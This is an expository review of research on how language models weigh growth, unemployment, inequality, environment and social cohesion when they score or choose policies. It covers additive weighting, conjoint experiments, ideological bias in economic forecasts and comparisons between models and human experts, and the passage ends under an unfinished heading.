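# How language models weight economic, environmental and social indicators when evaluating policy

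## Indicators, weights and policy verdicts

Policy appraisal compares what different courses of action would cost and achieve. Governments do it before they raise a tax or reform a benefit, and it is usually difficult because a policy improves some things people care about and worsens others. A carbon tax, for example, may cut emissions but raise household bills. People now put such questions to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user describes a policy, with or without figures for its projected effects, and the model returns a score, a choice between options or some paragraphs of advice. Reaching a verdict requires weighing the effects against one another. Users usually don't say how to do this, but models tend to answer anyway.

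In two documented uses, the British government does not ask a model to make the trade-off between indicators. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises the impact assessments that departments write for new regulation, has built a prompt that drafts its opinions in house style. The committee had difficulty setting how severe the drafts should be, because a critical setting produced objections to everything and a lenient one missed real gaps in the analysis. It also reported that AI can check whether an assessment follows the UK government's appraisal manual, the *Green Book* (2026), but cannot judge whether the assumptions behind a cost-benefit analysis are defensible in the policy context. These findings come from the committee's working experience with tools it does not name, and it published no test alongside them.

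The other use is Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes. The science department's transparency record, *DSIT: Consult* (2025), states that the tool makes no policy decisions and that civil servants review its output. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers working on the same responses agreed exactly on 65%. Reviewers started from the tool's themes, which probably makes the tool look more accurate than it is. Ministers can use a count of themes to see which concerns recur, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

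### Dashboards and single indices

An indicator measures one outcome of a policy. Economic indicators include GDP growth, the unemployment rate, prices and household income. Environmental indicators include greenhouse gas emissions and the level of fine particles in city air. Social indicators cover how resources are shared and how people get along. They include the poverty rate, the share of people who say that most others can be trusted, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 or 100 (one person has everything). These categories overlap, since unemployment also has social consequences and air pollution harms health as well as the environment.

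Statistical offices publish such figures either as a dashboard, which sets the indicators side by side, or as a composite index, which merges them into one number. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators to complement GDP, including disposable income per head, healthy life expectancy, the Gini index, loneliness and total emissions. A dashboard makes a country's strengths and weaknesses easy to find, but it cannot show whether the country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another deteriorates. The group conceded that part of GDP's strength is that it is a single figure.

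The group therefore recommended developing headline indices as well, but it did not agree on one and instead described two candidates. The first adjusts household disposable income per head for inequality. The second makes further deductions where health, the environment or some other dimension falls short of a benchmark. Both require deciding how much inequality offsets how much income, and the group acknowledged that there is no universally agreed method for this. Bizikova and Adhikari surveyed reactions to the report and found that some authors think GDP will keep its place until a rival index appears, while others think a single figure would defeat the purpose of the exercise.

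The economist Marc Fleurbaey, who advised the group, rejects the choice between a dashboard and an index. In *On dashboards and indicators*, Fleurbaey (2026) argues that a decision-maker who uses a dashboard and makes mutually consistent decisions has thereby ranked its dimensions, and that a numerical function can represent this ranking even if nobody has written it down. The same reasoning applies to a language model that judges policies if its judgements are consistent with one another, which is an empirical question. Fleurbaey also holds that a pluralist society cannot converge on one index, because egalitarians, libertarians, meritocrats and utilitarians disagree about what to measure and how much priority the worst-off deserve. He would give each reasonable school its own index, a choice that a model does not offer if it gives everyone the same verdict.

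An index can also produce verdicts its users doubt. The Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare adds up benefits such as consumption and unpaid work, all valued in money, and deducts the estimated cost of inequality, pollution and other harms. In *Modelling the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare*, Dallinger, Van Eynde and colleagues (2026) used it in a simulation of the Spanish economy to test a carbon tax, income redistribution and shorter working hours. All three together raised the index most. Shorter hours alone lowered it, which the researchers had not expected. The index counts consumption as a benefit, so any policy that reduces spending lowers that part of the total. Its developers have long disagreed about whether to count leisure, and a different choice could reverse the verdict on working hours. Dallinger and her co-authors concluded that the index understates environmental costs.

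### The additive model

The simplest way to get from several indicators to one verdict is to score each of them and add up the scores:

V = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ is the level of indicator i that the policy would bring about, for example growth of 2% a year. The function vᵢ converts that level into a score between 0, for the worst level under consideration, and 1, for the best. The policy's total, V, is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by its weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. The conversion into scores can also involve a value judgement. For example, analysts often take the logarithm of income because they judge that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

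Take two invented policies, scored for growth, equality and environment.

| | Growth | Equality | Environment | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With a weight of 0.6 on growth and 0.2 each on equality and the environment, A wins with a total of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. An evaluator who accepts the same forecasts but shifts enough weight to equality and the environment will prefer B. If those two split the remaining weight equally, A wins only when growth's weight is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Weights of one third each therefore favour B, by 0.57 to 0.50, so equal weights are no more neutral than any others. The UN's Human Development Index weights its dimensions equally, and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP described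 this practice as transparent, easy to communicate and "essentially arbitrary".

A weight expresses a rate of exchange between indicators. Suppose the growth scale runs from 0% to 4% a year and the equality scale from a Gini coefficient of 40 down to 30. Policy A then delivers growth of 3.2% and a Gini of 36, and policy B delivers 1.6% and 34. With a weight of 0.6 on growth and 0.2 on equality, one percentage point of growth adds 0.15 to the total and one point off the Gini adds 0.02, so the evaluator would accept a Gini 7.5 points higher in return for one more point of growth. The claim that equality matters more than growth is true or false only once the two changes being compared are specified. Four points of growth outweigh a ten-point fall in the Gini, by 0.60 to 0.20, but the same fall outweighs one point of growth, by 0.20 to 0.15.

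Fleurbaey uses this property when he measures individual well-being. He expresses every dimension in units of one of them, usually income, which requires only the ratio of each weight to the weight on income. The same method works for the two policies, with growth as the unit. To the growth-minded evaluator, B's advantages in equality and environment are together worth 0.8 of a percentage point of growth, but growth under B is 1.6 points lower.

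Because the scores run from worst to best, the weights depend on how far apart worst and best are. Suppose the same evaluator, with the same rates of exchange, compares policies whose Gini coefficients run from 50 to 30. The equality scale now covers twice as much inequality, so when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, equality's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.33, while growth has 0.50 and the environment 0.17. The evaluator's preferences are unchanged, and it still prefers A to B. Decision analysts handle this with swing weighting, which, according to the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, takes account of both the gap between the best and worst options on a criterion and the criterion's importance. Weights estimated from language models also depend on these ranges, so a finding that models favour employment and equality over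 growth applies to the particular ranges the researchers showed them.

Adding weighted scores also assumes that a gain on one indicator can make up for a loss on any other. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, reject this assumption for measures of sustainable well-being, because more income does not replace health or a stable climate. One alternative is the geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a very low score on one indicator greatly reduces the total. With a weight of 0.45 for growth and 0.275 for each of the other two indicators, policy A scores higher on the sum, by 0.55 to 0.54, but policy B scores higher on the geometric mean, by 0.52 to 0.50, because A's 0.3 on the environment lowers its total more. A stricter rule might reject any policy that scores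 below 0.35 on the environment, and A would then lose whatever the weights. In the review's example, which applied several such methods to countries, the rankings changed significantly with the method, though methods that allow full compensation gave similar rankings.

The additive form is therefore an approximation when applied to a language model. Researchers can estimate its weights from a series of choices using ordinary statistics, but it will mislead them wherever the model behaves as if some outcome had a minimum acceptable level.

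### Weights, reasons and where a verdict goes wrong

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP lists both as possible sources of weights for an index. The same distinction applies to language models. A stated weight is the importance a model assigns to an indicator when asked directly, for instance to divide 100 points among growth, equality and the environment. A revealed weight is the importance an observer infers from the model's choices or scores over many cases. Many cases are needed because one choice gives little information about the weights. Choosing A over B, for example, shows only that the weight on growth exceeds 0.43, if the additive model holds and the other two weights are equal.

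The weights a model states can conflict with the weights its choices imply. If a model lists weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 but picks policy B, its choice is inconsistent with those weights, unless it combined the weighted scores in some way other than adding them.

A model's explanation of a single verdict is faithful if it identifies what produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader. Many explanations are both, but neither property guarantees the other. Suppose a model recommends policy B over policy A and cites B's lower emissions. If a worse emissions figure for B would not have changed the recommendation, but a slightly better growth figure for A would have, the explanation is plausible but misleads the reader about what determined the choice. Researchers often test for this by comparing the model's stated reason with the driver of the choice, which is the attribute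 that contributed most according to a statistical model of the choices. The driver need not be the attribute with the largest weight. Under the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, equality and the environment count equally, but the environment drives the choice of B because the two policies differ by 0.4 on the environment and only 0.2 on equality.

Reaching a verdict on a policy involves estimating its effects, weighting them, combining them and giving reasons. Analysts divide the work this way, but a language model may have no internal steps that correspond to these. The division is useful because each step can fail separately, but it is hard to apply because the failures look alike in the model's output. For example, a user might give growth a weight of 0.6, describe policies A and B without figures, and get back a recommendation of B. The model may have put too much weight on the environment. It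 may have used exactly the user's weights but underestimated A's growth. If it scores A's growth at 0.5 instead of 0.8, A's total falls to 0.44, below B's. Or it may have forecast and weighted everything as the user would, then ruled A out for breaching an environmental minimum that the user never set. In all three cases, the model could give the same explanation, citing B's lower emissions.

Including the projected effects in the question makes a disagreement about A's growth less likely to be mistaken for a disagreement about values. Some uncertainty remains, because a model can still discount the figures it receives. Many policy questions include no figures, and the verdict then depends first on the model's own estimate of what the policy would do.

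## How models estimate a policy's effects, including effects on social cohesion

A model's estimate of a policy's effects can easily be mistaken for the weight it gives an indicator. Suppose a government plans to raise the minimum wage, and everyone agrees that low earners' pay would rise by 10%. An evaluator scores pay from 0 (no rise) to 1 (a 10% rise) and low-wage employment from 0 (a 4% fall) to 1 (no fall). It gives employment a weight of 0.7 and pay a weight of 0.3. Under the additive model, leaving the minimum wage alone scores 0.7. If the evaluator expects the increase to eliminate 1% of low-wage jobs, the increase scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825, so the evaluator prefers it. If it expects a 3% loss, the increase scores 0.475 with the same weights, and the evaluator prefers to leave the minimum wage alone.

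Suppose an economist who is sure the loss would be 3% sees the evaluator support the increase. Under the economist's forecast, only an evaluator that gave employment a weight below 0.57 would support it, so the economist underestimates the weight this evaluator gives employment.

### Errors about economic effects

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' mistakes about economic effects lean to one side of politics in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. They started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding pairs a treatment with an outcome, such as a tax and business investment, and records whether the original researchers found a positive, negative or mixed effect, or none. Four language models then stated, without seeing the result, which sign supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each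 expect. The researchers classed a finding as contested if the models' majority votes for the two camps differed, which gave them 1,056 cases. Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications; one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%.

The researchers then gave 20 models each finding's context, treatment and outcome, and asked for the sign of the effect. Thirteen were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and seven were open models from Meta and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. Every model did worse on contested findings than on the rest. Closed models averaged 61% on contested findings and 75% on the others, and open models averaged 52% and 64%.

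In 878 of the contested cases, the published sign matched what one of the two camps expected. The models were usually more accurate when the sign matched the interventionist camp's expectation. The last column below is the number of errors that leaned towards intervention minus the number that leaned towards markets, divided by the total number of errors.

| | Correct when the result fits interventionist expectations | Correct when it fits market expectations | Gap in points | Lean of errors towards intervention |
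|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3% |
| Open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B (widest gap) | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |

Seventeen of the 20 models had a gap in the interventionist direction. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had small gaps in the opposite direction, and Lee and colleagues found that the most recent models they tested were drifting that way. The averages combine several generations of models, so they may not describe the model a given user has.

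The accuracy gap probably overstates the models' slant. The published results fitted interventionist expectations in 57.7% of the 878 cases. When the models' answers matched one camp's expected sign, it was the interventionist one only slightly more often, 59.5% of the time. A forecaster who knew only how published results usually turn out, and guessed in those proportions, would be right about 58% of the time when the result fits interventionist expectations and 42% of the time when it fits market ones. That is a gap of about 15 points without any slant relative to the literature. When Lee and colleagues matched findings of similar difficulty, the average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, but the forecaster's gap would also remain after such matching.

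The direction of the errors is a better test, because a forecaster who was guessing would err equally often in each direction. By that measure, closed models lean only slightly towards intervention on average, though some lean strongly. The researchers acknowledge that the published record may also be skewed, because journals and authors select which questions to study and which results to print.

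The accuracy gap was 20 points in health, 15 in welfare and redistribution, and 1 in trade, where the sample was small. Rewording the prompt made little difference, and adding one worked example from either camp did not reliably remove the gap. The researchers could compare two Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The gap existed before tuning and grew from 10 to 20 points in the smaller model and from 12 to 16 in the larger one.

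These results concern the sign of an effect, but evaluating a policy also requires knowing the effect's size. In the minimum-wage example, both forecasts are job losses, so a model could get the sign right and still favour the wrong policy. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) offers some evidence on size that is more favourable to the models. The study gave models the plans that economists file before they see their results, and compared the models' forecasts with 3,068 estimated effects from 39 papers, all released after the models' training cut-offs. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than assuming no effect or the average effect of other papers. However, both benchmarks are simple, and a research plan describes an intervention in far more detail than most people give a chatbot.

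Good average accuracy can also hide failures on surprising cases. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published findings about policies and reports that they systematically fail on the counter-intuitive ones. Users cannot easily tell in advance which policies will have counter-intuitive effects.

### Policies the source did not propose

A model can also add to the policies under discussion. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around 85 policy briefs that scientists wrote about their own papers. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a brief on a paper about inequality and negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the air. In their own brief, the scientists warned that the owners of removal companies could earn windfall profits. The model's brief went further and proposed public or cooperative ownership, progressive income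 taxes in place of carbon taxes, cross-border subsidies and limits on profits.

The model listed profit caps, transfers to the Global South, public ownership and the tax reform under the heading of policy implications, so a policymaker would probably take them for the scientists' advice. Wu and colleagues report that the scientists' brief states none of them. That looks too strict for the profit caps and transfers, which the brief discusses, but the brief contains nothing corresponding to public ownership or the tax reform.

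The researchers picked this case to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often models fail this way. Qwen3-8B also had the widest accuracy gap in the test of economic findings, but one brief cannot establish a link between the failure and the accuracy gap.

### What counts as social cohesion

Social cohesion has no agreed unit, whereas economists who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree on how to count jobs. Researchers survey people about whether most people can be trusted, whether they feel they belong where they live, and how often they feel lonely. Other measures count volunteers, voters or members of local associations. A policy may improve one of these measures and worsen another.

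A single measure of cohesion can hide different, even opposite, changes. Grants to clubs that serve one religious group may deepen friendships within the group without improving its relations with neighbours. Social scientists call ties within a group bonding social capital and ties between groups bridging social capital. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulates communities with language models playing the residents, reports the two separately. It also separates trust in people of similar social and economic status from trust in people of distant status. An evaluator who gives a policy one cohesion score must decide how much each kind of tie and trust counts, so the score contains weights even if it looks like a forecast.

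Models also have less evidence to draw on. According to *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (Bina, Luong and colleagues, 2025), there is little published research or expert knowledge on how local policies affect well-being. This shortage is one reason to ask a model, but also a reason to doubt its answer, because its training data probably has the same gap.

### Scoring community strengthening with GPT-4

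Bina and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score 13 climate and sustainability policies that American local governments consider, including green roofs, congestion charges and a ban on plastic bags. They used eleven criteria. Two were climate mitigation (cutting emissions) and climate adaptation (coping with a changed climate), and the other nine were about quality of life, including health, convenience, the local economy and community strengthening. In each query, they described one policy and one criterion and asked for a rating from 1 to 10.

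Policies score higher on the community criterion if they would tend to build "stronger, more cohesive communities, fostering a sense of togetherness". GPT-4 was also prompted to assume that policies would be implemented at least adequately. A forecast would normally also have to account for poor implementation, since a badly run scheme may do little for a neighbourhood or even cause resentment.

To turn the ratings into a ranking, the researchers used TOPSIS, a standard method for comparing options on several criteria. It constructs an imaginary ideal policy with the best score on every criterion and an imaginary worst policy with the lowest. Each real policy then receives

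C = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is its distance from the ideal and d⁻ its distance from the worst, so that a policy matching the ideal gets 1. The researchers gave all eleven criteria equal weight. GPT-4 therefore supplied the estimated effects, while the weights were the researchers' choice.

Quality of life accounted for nine of the eleven criteria and so received 82% of the weight, which affected the results. Complete streets, which means designing roads for pedestrians, cyclists and buses as well as cars, ranked first. Electrifying municipal vehicles ranked seventh when all eleven criteria were combined, but second on the two climate criteria alone.

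The ratings are hard to compare across criteria because the template does not define what a 1 or a 10 means. In two answers printed by Bina and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers 6 for adaptation and 4 to 5 for mitigation, even though the first answer describes the ban as primarily a mitigation policy. The researchers found the answers sensible on their face. Each score may be reasonable on its own scale, but equal weighting counts a point for adaptation the same as a point for mitigation. Scores for community strengthening have the same problem, and there is no measure equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide to check them against.

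For comparison, members of the researchers' lab, mostly students with a few faculty, scored a longer list of policies from 0 to 5 on the nine quality-of-life criteria. The paper describes them as well informed but not expert. They received background information and could discuss their scores. The researchers averaged the scores, applied nine decision rules to the averages, and combined the results into one ranking.

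The two rankings have eleven policies in common, and the same four are at the top of both: complete streets, safe streets programmes, support for electric cars and bicycles, and nature-based measures such as wetlands. The paper calls the overall agreement rough but gives no correlation. The Spearman coefficient calculated from the printed rankings is 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The coefficient for the seven policies below the top four is zero. If TOPSIS is also used to rank the lab's scores, the coefficient for all eleven policies falls to 0.60.

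GPT-4, for example, ranked food rescue programmes, which pass on surplus food, tenth of the eleven, while the lab ranked them fifth and its members gave them 4.5 out of 5 for community strengthening. This may be partly because GPT-4's ranking included the two climate criteria and the lab's did not. The researchers compared only the overall rankings, so the reported agreement does not show that GPT-4 and the lab agreed about cohesion.

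Bina and colleagues call their study exploratory. They conclude provisionally that people can use GPT-4's scores to start a deliberation if they vet and revise them, and they warn that their human scorers may also be mistaken or biased. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and newer models might do better or worse. A council could perhaps use such scores to draw up a shortlist, but little evidence supports the order further down the list.

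### Choosing between homelessness policies

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with specialists. Its benchmark, from the United Nations University and IBM Research, has 170 scenarios in which a non-profit organisation must choose among four ways of helping homeless people. Forty scenarios are set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and ten have no location. GPT-4.1 generated the scenarios from the researchers' instructions and was also one of the six models tested, which may have given it some advantage.

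The scenarios describe the local situation and the options in prose, with no separate entry for projected effects. However, each option has a label for the human capability it mainly restores, taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten. One of these, affiliation, is the closest thing in the benchmark to social cohesion. It covers living with others, showing concern for them and having equal dignity.

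Most of the models chose the same top policy as one another in about 70% to 80% of scenarios, although IBM's small Granite model agreed less often. Agreement with the experts was lower. One expert per city, in three of the four cities, ranked the options in ten local scenarios and in the ten without a location. The paper reports these comparisons for Johannesburg and South Bend:

| | Scenarios | Same top choice | Rank correlation |
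|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | Local | 50% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | Local | 60% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | No location | 20% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | No location | 60% | 0.33 |
| The two experts | No location | 40% | 0.07 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Picking at random from four options would match the expert's first choice 25% of the time. Each row is based on ten scenarios, so the difference between 40% and 60% is two scenarios, which is too few to conclude that GPT-4.1 agrees with the South Bend expert more than the other expert does. The near-zero correlation between the experts is more informative, because if specialists disagree this much, matching one of them is a poor test of whether a model has judged a policy correctly.

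Four of the other models made choices closer to the Johannesburg expert's when the researchers told them to consider the geographical context, so the local setting seems to matter.

Le Coz and colleagues also found that the experts' first choices were more often policies that restored affiliation, such as peer support, or practical reason, such as skills training that helps people plan their own lives. GPT-4.1 more often put policies that protected life, bodily health and physical safety first. They interpreted this as a difference in values, with the model giving less priority to social ties and long-term independence.

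The experts and models may also have disagreed because they expected the policies to have different effects. In one Johannesburg scenario, about an open-air drug scene, the expert ranked a surge in policing first. GPT-4.1 ranked policing last and chose a supervised consumption site because it "saves most lives", which is a claim about the site's effects. An expert who expected the site to save few lives, or to attract more dealers, could give survival the same weight as GPT-4.1 and still choose policing. The same may be true of affiliation, because a model that predicts peer support is unlikely to reduce isolation will rank it low however much weight it gives to isolation. The benchmark had no questions about what each option was expected to achieve, so its results cannot show whether the disagreement came from different weights or different forecasts.

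The researchers estimated the policies' effects on social ties using a computer simulation of Barcelona with 80 agents. They ran it for three scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the local expert had chosen different policies. The simulation scores how well homeless people's needs are met, from 0 to 1. One of these needs is belonging, which covers family, friendship and intimacy. In one scenario, the expert's policy lowered the belonging score by 0.036 and GPT-4.1's policy raised it by 0.021. In another, the expert's policy lowered it by 0.016 and GPT-4.1's had no statistically significant effect. In the third, neither policy had a statistically significant effect.

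Le Coz and colleagues take the simulation as a sign that the models' recommendations could meet people's needs better overall. But another language model, DeepSeek-R1, translated each policy into changes in how the simulated people behave. If DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 make similar assumptions about what works, GPT-4.1's choices will do better in the simulation whether or not those assumptions are true.

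*GPS-Bench* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers rarely score simulations of this kind against actual outcomes. It proposes using public records to reconstruct the information available before a past decision, then comparing a model's predictions with the recorded actions and impacts. For cohesion, this would require measurements of trust or participation from before and after the policy, which governments often do not collect.

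### The missing experiment on cohesion

No published experiment appears to have models choose between policies that differ in their projected effects on trust, participation or cohesion. Two studies come close. *From Blueprint to Reality* creates eight kinds of community by combining dense or sparse social networks, high or low trust, and the presence or absence of a norm of reciprocity. It examines how people and models behave in each, which does not show how much a model would give up to move from one to another. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) varies the competence, benevolence and integrity of individual people and estimates how each affects the trust that models express. A test of policy weights would instead need to vary trust as a projected outcome of each policy.

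Such a test would have to express cohesion as a number with a stated range. For example, the share of adults who say that most people can be trusted could range from 30% to 40% across the policy options five years after the policy begins. The range should be one that a policy could plausibly produce, since a model may discount an implausible projection. Trust would also have to vary independently of unemployment, income and inequality. If every high-trust option also had low inequality, researchers could not tell which of the two influenced the model's choices. Repeating the experiment with volunteering or a sense of belonging in place of trust would check whether the result depends on the measure.

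A second version of the experiment would describe the same policies without projections and ask the model to forecast the trust figure before choosing. If the model responds to trust when given the figures, but forecasts almost no difference in trust without them, its forecasts assume that policy can do little for cohesion. If it forecasts a large difference and still chooses as though trust did not matter, it more likely gives trust a low weight.

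## Estimating weights by varying the projected outcomes

Researchers can vary the projected outcomes stated in a question about a policy and record how the model's verdict changes. Political scientists use this design, called a conjoint experiment, to study how voters and officials weigh several considerations at once, because asking people directly about their priorities is a poor guide to how they make such decisions.

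### How a conjoint experiment recovers weights

The researcher lists the outcomes that may matter and picks two or more levels for each. Each combination of levels makes one vignette, a short description of a policy with its projected effects. The respondent scores the vignettes or chooses between pairs of them. Because the levels vary independently, vignettes with high unemployment have on average the same inflation, growth and pollution as vignettes with low unemployment. Any difference between the two groups' average scores is therefore due to unemployment.

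Take an invented experiment with two outcomes and a score from 0 to 100.

| | Low inflation | High inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Low unemployment | 80 | 70 |
| High unemployment | 60 | 50 |

Policies with low unemployment average 75 and policies with high unemployment average 55, so high unemployment lowers the score by 20 points. By the same calculation, high inflation lowers it by 10 points. Dividing each effect by their total, 30, gives the weights for the additive model, 0.67 for unemployment and 0.33 for inflation. With more outcomes, researchers usually run a linear regression, which estimates all the effects together and gives a margin of error for each.

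The calculation produces one effect per outcome even when the effect of one outcome depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose the worst policy scored 30 instead of 50. High inflation would then lower the score by 10 points when unemployment is low and by 30 points when it is high. The calculation would give the average, 20 points, which is too large for the first case and too small for the second.

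### Seven outcomes and five policies

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, applied the method to economic policy. Each prompt cast the model as a minister or central bank governor of "Country X" deciding on a proposal: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a trade liberalisation, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. It then listed staff economists' two-year projections for seven outcomes, each set at one of two levels. The model had to answer with only a whole number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

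Seven outcomes with two levels each make 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which across five proposals gives 640 vignettes. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scored each vignette 100 times, for a total of 64,000 scores. Chupilkin used a setting that lets the model's answer vary between runs, so repeated scoring made the measurement of each vignette more precise. The evidence still consists of only 640 cases, and the paper's margins of error allow for this.

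The regression was

Score = a + b₁·Growth + b₂·Inequality + … + b₇·FinancialRisk + error

where each variable is 1 if the outcome is at its higher level and 0 if it is at its lower level. For the pooled estimates, Chupilkin also gave each of the five proposals its own baseline. The last column below divides each effect by the sum of all seven, ignoring signs.

| Outcome | Lower level | Higher level | Effect of higher level, in points | Weight |
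|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Stays near 5% | A higher rate | −15.9 | 0.21 |
| Environmental harm | CO₂ emissions and local pollution decrease | Both increase | −14.5 | 0.19 |
| Inequality | Gini falls by 2 points | Gini rises by 2 points | −14.3 | 0.19 |
| Financial risk | Financial system remains stable | Bank stress becomes more likely | −12.7 | 0.17 |
| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | Reaches 90% of GDP | −9.0 | 0.12 |
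| Inflation | Near 2% | Reaches 5% | −7.1 | 0.09 |
| Growth | 0.5 points above the IMF's forecast | 2 points above the IMF's forecast | +2.9 | 0.04 |

The average score fell from 69 with low unemployment to 53 with high unemployment, but only from 63 with high growth to 60 with low growth. Chupilkin concluded that the model responds most to unemployment, inequality, environmental harm and financial stability, and less to the traditional macroeconomic concerns of growth, inflation and debt.

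The five economic indicators together hold 62% of the weight, while the one environmental indicator and the one social indicator, inequality, hold 19% each. This split is partly a result of the design, which included more economic indicators than environmental or social ones. None of the seven indicators measured social cohesion.

The order of the outcomes, ranked by effect, changed with the proposal. Unemployment had the largest effect for the stimulus and the tax reform, inequality for trade and regulation, and financial risk for the interest-rate decision. High inflation took 12.9 points off the interest-rate decision and between 5.1 and 5.9 points off the other proposals. High growth added 5.5 points to the regulatory reform but made no detectable difference to the interest-rate decision. Chupilkin takes these shifts as a sign that models take economic logic into account. However, the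 prompts also changed the model's role, which may explain some of the difference, because a central bank governor has a particular duty to watch prices and banks.

### The same stimulus, scored by other models

Chupilkin then gave the 128 stimulus vignettes to four more models, again 100 times each. The effects, in points, were as follows.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
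|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −17.5 | −36.1 | −12.1 | −41.7 | −22.6 |
| Environmental harm | −11.5 | −22.6 | −6.8 | −10.4 | −15.4 |
| Inequality | −12.5 | −16.3 | −9.2 | −9.9 | −17.4 |
| Financial risk | −12.9 | −15.0 | −8.5 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −17.7 | −6.8 | −5.8 | −12.4 |
| Inflation | −5.9 | −6.9 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| Growth | +2.2 | +6.3 | +0.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
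| Weight on unemployment | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

All five models responded most to unemployment and least to growth and inflation. The raw effects exaggerate the differences between the models, because some spread their scores much more widely than others. For example, GPT-4o's effect for unemployment is three times Claude Haiku's, but the two give unemployment similar shares of their total weight. Claude Sonnet differs from the rest in placing more than half of its weight on unemployment.

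The agreement about unemployment may be partly due to the choice of proposal. Governments usually adopt a stimulus to create jobs, so one that leaves unemployment high has failed at its main purpose. GPT-4o mini also put unemployment further ahead of the other outcomes for the stimulus than for any other proposal. In the trade scenario, it put inequality slightly ahead of unemployment, and the other four models might have done the same.

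All five models are also old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released several generations since, and models from the same company can differ a good deal, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini do here. The numbers above are therefore weak evidence about any model a ministry would use today.

### Whether the effects add up

Chupilkin defends the additive model by noting that the regression explains more than 80% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's scores. The best and worst cases are another check. The seven pooled effects sum to 76.4 points, so the additive model predicts a gap of that size between a policy with the better level of every outcome and one with the worse level of every outcome. The actual average scores were 99.3 and 25.9, a gap of 73.4 points.

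This is close, but the comparison cannot detect interactions between pairs of outcomes, because they always cancel out, however many outcomes there are. In the invented example where the worst policy scores 30, the estimated effects are 30 points for unemployment and 20 for inflation. They sum to 50, the gap between the best and worst policies' scores, even though high inflation lowers the score three times as much when unemployment is also high.

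Comparing the midpoint between the best and worst scores with the average of all scores is more informative, because the two are equal under the additive model. In the invented example, the midpoint is 55 and the average is 60, which shows that there is an interaction. For GPT-4o mini, the midpoint is 62.6 and the average is 61.4. This small difference suggests little interaction, although interactions in opposite directions could offset one another.

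The paper's margins of error allow a fuller estimate because they depend on how far each vignette's average score lies from the regression's prediction. For GPT-4o mini and the stimulus, that distance typically works out to about 4 points. The additive model then accounts for roughly 84% of the variation in scores. Consistent departures from the model account for another 5% or 6%, and differences between runs of the same vignette account for the rest. Adding up the outcomes is therefore a good description of how GPT-4o mini scored these policies.

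The additive description fits some of the larger models less well. GPT-4o's effects sum to 121 points on a 100-point scale, so they must shrink for very good or very bad policies. Claude Sonnet's scores typically differ from the additive prediction by about 9 points. They averaged around 69 when unemployment was low and 28 when it was high, and half of all its scores were 25 or lower. This pattern would make sense if Sonnet treated low unemployment as close to a requirement, and the other outcomes mattered mainly for policies that met it. The scores of the individual vignettes could confirm this, but Chupilkin's summary statistics cannot.

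### Why growth counted so little

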